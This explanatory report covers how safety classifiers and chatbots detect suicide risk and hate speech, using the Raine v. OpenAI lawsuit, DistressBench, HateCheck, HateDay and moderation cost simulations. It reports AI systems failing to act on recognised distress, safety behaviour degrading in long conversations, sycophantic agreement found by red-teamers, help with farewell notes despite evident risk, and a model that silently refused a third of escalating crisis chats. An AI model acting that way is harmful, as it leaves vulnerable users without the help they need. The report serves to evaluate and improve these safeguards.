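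The table compares the methods on four invented chats. The estimated risk starts at 1%, and the system flags a chat when it reaches 30%. A direct statement of intent multiplies the odds by 200, a hint or a dark passage in a story by 1.5, and a remark about hopelessness by 5. All other messages, including the question about the cat, leave the odds unchanged.

| Method | One direct statement | Ten hints spread over 200 messages | Story with 15 dark passages in a row | Hopelessness, then the cat question 40 messages later |
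|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 67%, flag | 1.5%, pass | 1.5%, pass | 4.8%, pass |
| Running total | 67%, flag | 37%, flag | 82%, flag | 4.8%, pass |
| Window of 20 messages | 67%, flag | 1.5%, pass | 82%, flag | 4.8%, pass |
| Whole transcript, if the model reads it well | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |

The running total finds the scattered hints but also flags the novelist. It misses the last chat because it only adds up the risk of each message by itself, and the question about the cat showed no risk until the model connected it with the earlier remark. A company could use a running total, which takes little compute, to decide when a model that needs more compute should read the transcript, but this would still miss the last chat because its total stays low throughout.

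### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit over a teenager's death has made public alleged details of how OpenAI's moderation system scored his messages over several months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the system flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also allege that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

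If these figures are right, a system that scored each message separately, with a threshold of 0.9, would have had 23 messages to act on, so adding up weak signs wasn't the main difficulty.

According to the same complaint, his use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the share of messages that the system flagged may have changed little even as the weekly counts rose. A system that tracked the average score could have missed an increase that a simple count would have caught.

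The classifier allegedly scored the image at 0%, as one might expect if it scored the picture without the months of messages before it. Such a classifier has the same error limit as one that is given a sentence without its context.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to blame everyone else. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and that it gave the court the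 transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

The case was still pending at the start of December 2026. In January, a judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI, including this one, to proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues, because product liability law sets stricter standards. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October, mainly over OpenAI's claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

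### Detecting risk and acting on it

The Raines and OpenAI disagree about what caused the death, but both describe a system that detected signs of risk. The Raines say it flagged 377 messages, and OpenAI says it told the user more than 100 times to seek help. Their dispute is largely about whether the system's response was adequate.

A person in danger can't tell whether a system failed to detect the risk or failed to act on it, but the two failures need different fixes. If the classifier gives a dangerous message a low score, the developer can retrain it, lower the threshold or give it more context. If the score is high but the system doesn't respond usefully, a better classifier won't help. Someone has to decide what a flag should trigger, such as a different reply, a helpline banner, a human review or a message to a relative.

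The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. The comparison shows that the company had the technical means. But ending a conversation may not be the right response to a person in crisis, who may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. A system could instead refuse anything dangerous, keep talking and involve a human.

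OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of failure on the day the suit was filed, without discussing the case. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. Its example was a chatbot that correctly recommends a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its own rules. The first reply shows that the model could recognise the danger, so the later one is a failure to act on it. OpenAI also wrote that when its systems failed to block content they should have, the cause was usually a classifier that had underestimated how severe the content was. That is a failure of detection, and OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

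### How replies change over several turns

Most published evidence about long conversations comes from tests of the chatbot's replies. These tests show whether the chatbot uses what the user said earlier, but they can't measure how well a separate moderation classifier performs.

Anthropic tested Claude's replies separately from the classifier behind its helpline banner, and without the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's website. One test used single messages with a clear risk. Another used conversations of several turns and graded behaviour such as asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing. In a third test, newer models continued real conversations about mental health struggles that users had shared, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own, so it has to change an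 approach it appears to have already taken. The table gives the share of appropriate replies.

| Test of replies | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages. A company that tested only those would have thought Opus 4.1 nearly as good as its successors, although it responded inappropriately in 44% of the longer scenarios. The drop from the first row to the second doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the longer scenarios also included less obvious risks and more demanding standards. All three models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models do.

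The Raines point to a similar gap in OpenAI's tests. According to their complaint, the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 implies that GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. Here too, the dialogues may have been harder in other ways.

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. It found that newer models do much better when the crisis is obvious, but still have trouble with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A farewell note could be for a retiring colleague, so the model has to connect the request with earlier messages,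 such as the question about the cat.

### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, provides the most detailed evidence on the gap between recognising a crisis and responding to it. It tested 25 language models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and a checklist for each conversation, averaging about ten items weighted by importance. Another language model first drafted most of the checklists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft items and added 1,731 of their own. Three language models judged each reply against the checklist by majority vote.

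A model's score is the weighted share of items that its replies satisfied. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items about avoiding harm and 82.5% of those about recognising the crisis, but only 70.3% of those about practical resources and 46.0% of those about calming the situation.

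Rein and colleagues then looked at the conversations where a model had satisfied every item about recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of them (12,824 of 36,337), the reply missed at least one item about resources, such as the specific crisis service or safety step that the clinician wanted. Most of these replies gave advice that was too general or left something out. Among 200 that the team examined, 94.5% offered some route to human help during the conversation, and 82% did so in the final reply. If those shares hold for all the incomplete replies, models offered no route at all in about 2% of the crises they recognised, and none in the final reply in about 6%.

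Some models still failed at recognition. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only 20.2% of the recognition items, while the best model satisfied 93.3%. Detection is the more urgent problem for models like Llama 4 Maverick.

Another model detected risk but responded to it wrongly. It returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a safety filter. It gave no reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that rewarded refusals would have scored every missing reply as a success.

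The team also tested whether models left items out because they couldn't recognise a better reply. It showed 22 of the models two replies, one of which satisfied an item the model had missed, and asked which was better to send. It then revealed the item and asked which reply satisfied it. In cases that made up 85% of the weight the models had lost, the model could identify the reply that satisfied the item but hadn't preferred it. The models often defended the omission, particularly for items about resources. This suggests that many failures occur because the models and the clinicians disagree about what a good reply contains, and the experiment can't show which of them is right. Longer replies also had more chances to satisfy items, so part of the best model's lead may come from writing longer replies.

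Models scored lower on conversations of several turns than on single messages, 68.5% compared with 74.2%. Rein and colleagues don't claim that the extra length caused the drop. The longer conversations may have been harder or had stricter checklists, and nearly all had only three user messages, fixed in advance. The judges also gave credit only for the final reply. In 21% of the incomplete responses from these conversations, the model had offered a route to help earlier and didn't repeat it. Repetition may be unnecessary when a helpline number from two messages ago is still on the screen, but somebody whose danger has just increased may need to see it again.

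The team wanted to find the turn at which a conversation went wrong, but the clinicians could not agree. Their agreement on individual turns was barely better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, although it reached 0.64 on final replies in the same conversations. This makes it very hard to train a classifier to raise an alarm at the right moment, because experts may agree that a conversation ended badly without agreeing on when the system should have stepped in.

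Three turns are also far fewer than many people exchange with a chatbot. A separate part of *DistressBench* contains 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one small Gemini model fail. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20 conversations, most commonly excessive agreement with the user, which occurred in 15. This model's safeguards can therefore fail in long conversations, but because the testers were trying to cause failures, the result doesn't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

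### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to connect signs of risk from separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier statements that may matter in a serious situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. If they are relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT can use them to respond more cautiously, for example by withholding certain details or trying to calm the situation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separates them from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's replies.

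A safety summary can catch some of the risks that judging the whole transcript would catch, with much less computation. It also keeps more information than a running total, because it can record what the user said. If the summary records that a user felt hopeless on Monday, the model has a reason to be careful with the question about the cat on Thursday.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single conversation. It published these improvements in the rate of safe replies:

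| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

These figures come from OpenAI's internal tests on deliberately difficult conversations. The company didn't publish the rates before or after the change, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Even so, ChatGPT must have been giving unsafe replies in at least a third of the difficult long conversations about self-harm before the change. If the figures are relative increases, the earlier rate of safe replies can't have been above 67%, because one and a half times any higher rate would exceed 100%. If they are percentage points, it can't have been above 50%.

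The tests measured replies, so they don't show whether the improvement came from noticing more warning signs or from responding better to the same ones. OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later conversations. Neither score measures how often the system failed to write a note when it should have. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the notes rarely make ChatGPT overcautious.

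### The privacy cost

People tell chatbots things that they haven't told their families, perhaps because they expect each conversation to stand alone. A system that connects conversations creates a record of some of their most private statements. Staff might misuse it, hackers might steal it, and it might become evidence in a lawsuit, as the chat transcripts in the Raine case did. Users who know about the record may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, leaving the chatbot and any classifier with nothing to detect.

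Most of the people whose messages such a system reads are in no danger. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The system intrudes more on their privacy if it can also alert someone else. Parents can already receive safety notifications about their teenagers, and adults can opt in to having alerts sent to a person they choose. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

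A note that only changes ChatGPT's next reply is much less intrusive than a call to the police, so weaker evidence can justify it. OpenAI says the notes are narrow in scope and kept only for a short time, and these limits also reduce the harm from a leak or an error. It hasn't said how long it keeps the notes.

Those limits also reduce what the system can detect. Suppose a user drops one hint in each of ten conversations, and each hint multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the system writes a note only when a conversation is worrying on its own, it writes none, and the estimated risk never rises above 1.5%. To reach the 37% estimate, it would have to store information from every slightly sad conversation, including those of the many people who are only having a bad month. A company could store only a running total, which would reveal less than a written note if it leaked. But a user who wanted to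 correct a mistake would see only a number, with no record of which messages had raised it.

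## Measuring accuracy when harmful text is rare

Most people whose messages a safety system scans are in no danger, and most posts on a social network are not hateful. When harmful text is this rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. A classifier can therefore do very well on a test set and badly on a platform, even if its error rates are the same on both.

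### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on three numbers: the prevalence π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N texts, πN are harmful, and the classifier flags πrN of them. It also flags (1 − π)fN of the harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000. At that prevalence, a classifier that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 232 hateful tweets and 997 of the 99,710 others, so only 19% of its flags would be correct. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only 0.026% of the other tweets, or about one in 3,900.

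The table applies the formula to several prevalences, always with a recall of 80%.

| Prevalence | Precision if f is 1% | f needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 81% | 0.47% |
| 0.7% | 36% | 0.063% |
| 0.29% | 19% | 0.026% |
| 0.05% | 4% | 0.0044% |

Overall accuracy hides this problem. In the example, a program that flags nothing labels 99.71% of the tweets correctly, while the classifier that finds 232 hateful tweets labels only 98.9% correctly. A company that chose by accuracy would therefore pick the program that finds no hateful tweets.

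A balanced test set can also put two classifiers in the wrong order. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns of this for the area under the precision-recall curve, and the same thing can happen with F1:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| F1 when half the texts are hateful | 92 | 75 |
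| F1 when 0.29% are hateful | 9 | 62 |

Classifier A wins easily on the balanced set. On the platform, 95% of its flags would be wrong.

### Average precision

One pair of precision and recall figures describes a classifier at one threshold. To draw a precision-recall curve, a researcher lowers the threshold in steps and plots both figures at each one. Recall rises or stays the same as the threshold falls, while precision usually drops. Average precision is the area under this curve, which *Resolving power* (2023) describes as the average precision over all values of recall.

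Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each harmful message in a ranked list. Suppose a classifier ranks ten messages by score, and the three harmful ones come first, third and sixth. The precision is 1/1 at the first harmful message, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, so the average precision is 0.72.

If we replace each of the seven harmless messages with 100 similar ones that get the same score, the harmful messages move to positions 1, 102 and 303, and average precision falls to 0.34. The AUC stays at 0.81 because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

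Researchers disagree about whether to prefer AUC or average precision. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that such plots can mislead when harmful cases are rare, because people misread what a high specificity implies. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that average precision is generally better for comparing models when harmful cases are rare. They show that average precision can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive labels are more common. A hate-speech model's average precision could then rise more from better detection of abuse against a frequently attacked group than from the same improvement for a less frequently attacked group.

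The two arguments concern different decisions. A platform that wants to know what share of its flags will be correct needs precision at its own prevalence, which AUC can't provide. A researcher choosing between two models has good reason to report both measures.

### HateCheck

Many hate-speech tests contain a far higher proportion of hate than any platform does. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), one of the best known, has 3,728 short English test cases, of which 68.8% are hateful. They are divided into 29 functional tests that each check one ability. Eighteen of these cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Most cases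 come from templates that repeat the same sentence for seven different groups.

The HateCheck paper tests four systems: two BERT encoders trained on different sets of tweets, Perspective, and SiftNinja, a commercial filter. The last row of the table shows results for a program that flags everything.

| System | Hateful cases correct | Non-hateful cases correct | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
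| BERT, Davidson tweets | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 68.8% |

Three of the four systems did worse overall than the program that flags everything, so the totals are a poor guide. The individual tests are much more useful, because a developer could use each result to decide what training examples to add. Perspective was right about only 3.8% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, like the one about Muslims, and 16% of those that quote hate to condemn it. The first BERT model recognised 35% of test cases aimed at women and about 70% of the same sentences aimed at other groups.

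A good result on HateCheck is less informative than a bad one because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, passing a test only shows that a model lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck has no conversations or new slang, and it leaves out jokes because people disagree about which ones are hateful. It also can't predict precision on a platform, where almost every post is harmless and few resemble HateCheck's carefully chosen contrasts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten more languages. It has 36,582 cases, of which 69.7% are hateful, nearly the same share as in the original.

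### HateDay

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well classifiers do on ordinary posts. The team drew random samples from all the tweets posted on September 21, 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. The team then tested Perspective, two language models with 8 billion parameters each, and open classifiers trained on hate speech.

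| Test texts | Share hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, in six of the languages | about 70% | 87.2% |
| Academic hate-speech datasets | varies | 40% |
| Representative tweets | 0.7% | 9.4% |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance in real settings. They are right if performance means the share of flagged texts that are harmful. But much of the drop in average precision occurs simply because harmful texts are rarer in the tweets than in HateCheck. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of harmful texts, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains, so random guessing would score about 70% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets.

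To see how large this effect can be, suppose the scores of hateful and non-hateful texts each follow a bell curve, with averages one standard deviation apart. The classifier's average precision is about 87% if 70% of the texts are hateful, but about 3% if 0.7% are. Rarity alone could therefore produce a larger drop than the one in the table. The real classifiers probably score above 3% because most tweets look nothing like hate, whereas HateCheck's harmless sentences closely resemble it.

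The 9.4% also averages strong and weak systems. The best system for each sample averaged about 20%, ranging from 6.5% for Turkish to 42.9% for India. The two language models were at a disadvantage because each tweet's score was the share of three runs that ended in "hateful", which left only four possible scores for ranking tweets.

Even the best systems raised many false alarms and missed many hateful tweets. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any of the 12 samples. The main cause of false alarms was offensive language that attacks no group, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." Such language made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so a classifier that confuses the two even occasionally will raise many false alarms. Other high-scoring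 tweets quoted hate, differed from a hateful statement by only a few letters, or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation.

The hateful tweets that classifiers missed disproportionately involved hate based on politics or gender. Political hate was more common in most of the samples than in the research datasets for the same language or country. Average precision was higher where the targets of hate in the datasets matched those in the samples (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant relationship with the amount of training data, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters more than their number.

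The correlation is based on only 12 samples, though, and differences in prevalence make them harder to compare. Hate made up 1.7% of Indian tweets and 0.5% of American ones, and the lower prevalence by itself reduces precision in the United States. Some samples also contain very few hateful tweets. Kenya's has 31, and its average precision of 9.1% has a margin of error of 6.1 points.

### Why the two prevalence figures differ

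The average prevalence of hate in HateDay is 0.7%, more than twice the 0.29% in the 2026 study. Both use tweets from the same day, and the gap is mainly due to their different definitions of hate. HateDay counts attacks on people for their politics, such as "Greens are vermin". The later study follows Twitter's policy at the time, which covered characteristics such as race, religion and gender, but not political views.

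For example, HateDay found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful and that up to 66% of this hate was political. Removing that much would leave about 0.34%, fairly close to the later study's 0.25%. The choice of samples explains little of the gap between the two studies' averages. HateDay's 0.7% covers languages and countries, while the later study's 0.29% covers only languages, but adding the four countries to the later average leaves it at 0.29%.

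The later study also gives a third figure, 0.23%, which weights each language by its number of tweets. This is the right figure for estimating totals, and it corresponds to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages. For a user who reads in a single language, the prevalence in that language matters more. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day in a chronological feed would see more than one hateful tweet a day in French, but about one every five days in Portuguese.

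All these tweets date from 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X). The platform's users, rules and slang have changed since, so neither study measures how common hate is there today.

### Poor verdicts but useful rankings

The 2026 study has 540,000 labeled tweets, more than twice as many as HateDay. For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues took 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 sampled in proportion to their early likes, replies and reposts. They again found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Perspective was the best scoring system in all eight languages, with average precision ranging from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French.

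They also tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released long after the tweets appeared. Its yes-or-no verdicts on the tweets had high recall but very low precision. The prompt may have contributed to the low precision, because it told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the study's definition for annotators required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. The test used one prompt without examples, so it doesn't show the best GPT-5.1 could do, and it is weak evidence about newer models.

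Perspective and the other scoring systems were much better at ranking tweets. Half of all hateful tweets ranked within the top 3.2% of scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a moderator who read that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, which is about 16 times the rate from reading tweets at random. Automatically deleting every tweet in the top 3.2% would be unreasonable, since about 21 out of 22 deletions would be mistakes.

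HateDay includes a formula for the amount of reading this requires. The share of all posts that moderators must review is

review share = recall × prevalence / precision

People using the classifiers in HateDay would have had to review at least 10% of each day's tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reviewing 1% would have found only 20% to 40% of them in most samples.

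### A simulated review team

Five months after they were posted, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The rest include tweets that users deleted themselves, so Twitter's own moderation removed fewer than 20% of them. Once the team accounted for differences between tweets and between accounts, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to.

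Tonneau and colleagues then simulated what a team of moderators could do with a good ranking. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, meaning its likes, replies and reposts in the first ten minutes. Moderators review the highest-ranked tweets first. Each works eight hours a day and reviews 100 tweets an hour, and three must review every tweet, so M moderators can settle

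M × 100 × 8 / 3

tweets a day, or about 267 each.

To model current staffing, the team used the moderator counts that X reported in October 2023 and assumed that moderators spent 31% of their time on hate speech. Under these assumptions, moderation would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. English, French and German users would see a meaningful reduction, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would see almost none. The languages differ in their volume of tweets and in how well classifiers rank those tweets, and X had not assigned its moderators to match these differences.

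Larger reductions need many more people. The table gives the requirements for all eight languages, with costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators to prevent 80% of engagement | Cost of that | Cost of finding 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 5.5% |
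| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets costs less overall than finding the tweets, because a few of them attract most of the engagement. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% of hateful tweets accounted for 80% of the total engagement. In German, however, preventing 80% of engagement would cost $21 million, compared with $14 million to find 80% of hateful tweets.

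The team compares these costs with the largest fines regulators can impose. For English, preventing 80% of engagement would cost 1.3% of revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%. The German cost of $21 million is less than half the €50 million maximum under the law then in force in Germany. They therefore conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of a technical limit.

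The simulation supports a weaker version of that claim, that ranking makes human review affordable under several favourable assumptions. It counts every hateful tweet that moderators review as removed. Yet the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately on the three labels, with a kappa of 0.50, so real moderators would miss some hate and remove some legitimate posts. Because the simulated moderators never make mistakes, the second and third reviewers add cost without improving accuracy, and the table can't show how much accuracy a platform would lose by dropping them.

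The measure of success is also partly circular. The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes to rank the tweets, then counts that same engagement as prevented, although in practice it would already have happened. Moderators could prevent only later engagement, which early engagement predicts imperfectly, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

The cost estimates could be too high or too low. According to the paper, they are an upper bound, because platforms often use one reviewer per tweet and have private data that could improve the ranking. According to its supplement, they are also a lower bound, because they cover only wages and leave out managers, training and equipment. They also leave out the harm to moderators from reading abuse all day. A platform that wanted to repeat the simulation would need another classifier, because Perspective shuts down at the end of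 2026.

Comparing the cost of moderation with the maximum fine may overstate a company's incentive to moderate, because a company that expects a small fine, or none, has less reason to pay for moderators. In the sample, German hate was removed no more often than hate in languages without such a law.

### Signs of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

Suicide risk is also rare among chatbot users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly active users have conversations that show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.2 million people a week, assuming about 800 million weekly users, the estimate in IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent,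 whereas the figure for users counts only explicit signs.

If 0.05% of messages are harmful, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would be right about only one flagged message in 26. A system that does more than show a helpline banner therefore needs a second check. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

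False alarms also make prevalence hard to estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 80% flags 0.22% of users. If its false positive rate is 0.10%, the true prevalence is 0.15%, or 1.2 million people. If the rate is 0.05%, the prevalence is 0.21%, or 1.7 million, and if the rate is 0.15%, the prevalence is 0.09%, or 0.7 million. A difference of one false alarm per 2,000 users therefore moves the estimate by half a million people. OpenAI gave neither the recall nor the false positive rate behind its figures, so outsiders can't calculate how uncertain the figures are.

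Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it selects for difficulty. In a test using more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Such a test gives developers enough cases to compare two models, but it can't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI says the error rates don't represent average traffic.

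## Finding and counting the cases a classifier missed

False positives usually come to light because a reviewer reads the flagged text or its writer complains, but harmful text that the classifier misses usually goes unnoticed. It gets a low score, no reviewer sees it, and the company records it as harmless. If a classifier flags 100 messages and reviewers confirm that 80 are harmful, its precision is 80%, but nobody can tell from those 100 messages whether it missed 4 others or 400. Retraining on reviewers' decisions corrects false positives but very few misses, because reviewers rarely see the misses.

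In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), people labelled a random sample of posts on the social network Bluesky and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled only six of them, a recall of 22%. All six were among the ten posts with a kind of harm that Bluesky labels automatically. The other 17 needed a moderator's decision, and moderators usually see only posts that users report or software flags. Because the sample contained so few harmful posts, the true recall could be from about 9% to 42%.

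### Searching the unflagged text

The most dependable way to find misses is to have people read a random sample of unflagged texts. This doesn't require guessing what the misses look like, but it is slow. If 0.15% of unflagged texts are harmful, a reviewer who reads 3,000 of them will find four or five on average.

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on texts that scored just below the threshold. They divide the texts into bands by score, read a different share of each band, and scale up the misses they find in each band to estimate the total. In this invented example, the classifier has scored a million messages and the threshold is 0.5.

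| Score | Messages | Messages read | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.2 | 970,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 485 |

The classifier caught an estimated 6,000 of 7,485 harmful messages, so its recall is about 80%. The reviewers read 3,000 unflagged messages and found 51 misses instead of four or five. But a single message in the lowest band accounts for 485 of the estimated misses. The estimated recall would be 86% if the reviewers had found none there, and 71% if they had found three. Skipping the lowest band would save most of the work, but the reviewers would then miss the harmful messages that the classifier gets most wrong, such as an insult made from an ordinary word.

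A company can also run a second, more sensitive system over a sample of texts and send experts the ones that it flags but the classifier doesn't. A language model that is too slow to check every message can work well as the second system. The experts then read far fewer harmless texts, but they see only the misses that the second system flags.

The overlap between two systems' finds gives an estimate of how many harmful texts both missed, provided that one system's misses are unrelated to the other's. Suppose the classifier finds 100 harmful messages, the second system finds 120, and 90 are on both lists. The classifier found 75% of the second system's messages. If it also found 75% of all harmful messages, there are about 133 in total. The two systems found 130 between them, so both missed about three. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject this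 method for combining internal audits with users' appeals, because both tend to find the same obvious errors. Two classifiers probably have the same problem, since one is more likely to miss an indirect message if the other does, so the number both missed could be well above three.

### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used all three kinds of sampling to audit 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and helped fund a fifth author's research. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and who may differ from other users.

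The chatbot Ash has two safeguards. Its developers trained it to recognise suicide and self-harm risk and offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number. Separately, a safety classifier checks the user's messages, but not the chatbot's replies, and can display a banner with crisis resources.

For the audit, a language-model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier hadn't. In September, one positive check was enough to flag a conversation. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing, so in December the team required three positive checks.

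| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

Among the conversations that the judge flagged, the classifier caught 456 and missed 80, so its recall there was at most

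456 / (456 + 80) = 85%

This is a maximum because the psychologists didn't check the 456. If 100 of them were false alarms, the recall would be 82%.

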